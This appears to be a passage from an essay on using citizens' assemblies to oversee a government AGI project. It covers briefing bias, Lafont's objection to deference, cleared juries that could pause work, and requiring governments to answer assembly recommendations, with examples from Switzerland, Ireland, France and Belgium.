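Whoever selects what an assembly's members read can influence what they recommend, even when everyone involved is honest. In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, the political theorist John Pitseys argues that political information can be clear or complete, but not both, and is never neutral. Somebody has to shorten a thousand pages to twenty before the members can be briefed. Pitseys also argues that the people negotiating a decision should not judge how much openness it needs. A project's managers would have both roles if they prepared the assembly's briefings.

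The Swiss assembly had a milder version of this problem. The center that organized it belongs to EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and one of the center's professors gave the introductory talk. Members later proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. On average, they also left with a more favorable view of AI than they arrived with. In the exit survey, they rated the center's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may well have been right, since learning about a subject often makes it less frightening, but they couldn't easily have noticed an argument that nobody presented to them.

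The choice of question can matter as much as the briefing. Companies that sell or use AI agents helped bring about the Stanford forum, and participants discussed how companies should develop and deploy agents. If an assembly were asked how the government should run an AGI project, it would likewise start from the assumption that there should be one.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen citizens who would study AI for three months and then select three constitutions for AI models. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train their models to follow one of the three. This would give the council real power, but government and industry experts would compile the materials its members study. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the White House had reportedly just told to stop publishing its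 findings, would probably play a central part in that work. An administration could therefore influence the council's choices through the study materials, without overruling it.

One partial remedy is to have outside groups vet the briefings, as they did for the Stanford forum. For an AGI project, Congress could also let supporters and opponents each write part of the briefing, and assembly members could call their own witnesses. Secrecy weakens all of these remedies because people without access can't notice when a classified briefing leaves out an important study, as they could with an open one.

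### Lafont's objection

Even a perfectly balanced assembly would include only a tiny fraction of the public. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that letting such a group decide would mean asking everyone else to defer to it blindly. Members change their minds during the process while the people outside do not, which weakens supporters' claim that the members are like the rest of the public. If the assembly splits 60 to 40, a citizen at home cannot tell which side she would have joined. A member who shares her age and education may share none of her values and, unlike a legislator, never has to seek her vote.

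Citizens defer to legislators too, but Lafont does not think this deference has to be blind. Voters can choose representatives whose values they know, follow what they do and vote them out. She wants mini-publics to challenge official decisions, draw attention to neglected problems and start public debate, so that other citizens can change their minds for reasons they have examined themselves.

Secrecy makes her objection much stronger. Citizens who doubt an open assembly can read its briefing and decide whether its arguments are convincing. If a cleared jury announces that an AGI system is safe enough to use, citizens have only the verdict. The jurors cannot explain what persuaded them, and a critic who has seen different evidence cannot explain why the jurors were wrong. The problem Sagar identifies with congressional committees therefore applies to a jury too, even though jurors have no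 party or budget to defend and the agency cannot cultivate them for years.

The political scientists Mark Warren and John Gastil have replied that people can sensibly use a mini-public as a trusted source of information and still decide for themselves. In Oregon, about two dozen randomly chosen voters have studied some ballot measures and written a page of findings for the official voters' pamphlet. Ireland went further in 2017, when an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion, and 66% of voters then agreed in a referendum to remove the constitutional ban. Voters didn't have to defer to the assembly, because its arguments were public and its recommendation was not binding. This answers Lafont well for an open assembly on AGI. The United States has no national referendum, so Congress would have to vote instead, preferably after an election in which candidates had taken a position.

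The reply does not work for a cleared jury whose verdict takes effect immediately. A more modest defense would let the jury stop work but never authorize it. If the jury found that a test had failed, work would pause while Congress considered what to do. If it found no failure, the project would still need every other approval the law required. Citizens would then defer to the jury only when it was cautious, though a mistaken pause could also do harm in a race to build AGI.

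### A duty to answer

A government can easily ignore an assembly that has no binding power. When France convened 150 citizens for its climate convention in 2019, President Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". His government then weakened or dropped many of them, and in early 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

The German-speaking community of eastern Belgium has a stronger arrangement. Since 2019, its parliament has had to debate the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and give reasons for rejecting any of them. Congress could require the president to respond publicly to an AGI assembly's recommendations within, say, 60 days, and both chambers to vote on the main ones before giving the project more money. The assembly could then meet again to question the officials who rejected its advice.

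The president might say he rejected a recommendation for classified reasons. Sometimes that would be true, for instance if the assembly had unknowingly proposed something that would expose a spy. The law could require him to name the recommendation and the type of secret involved, and require Congress's auditors to confirm that the secret was relevant. If he could not meet these requirements, he would have to explain his reasons publicly or accept the recommendation. He should find it hard to use secrecy to justify refusing to say who could give the system orders.
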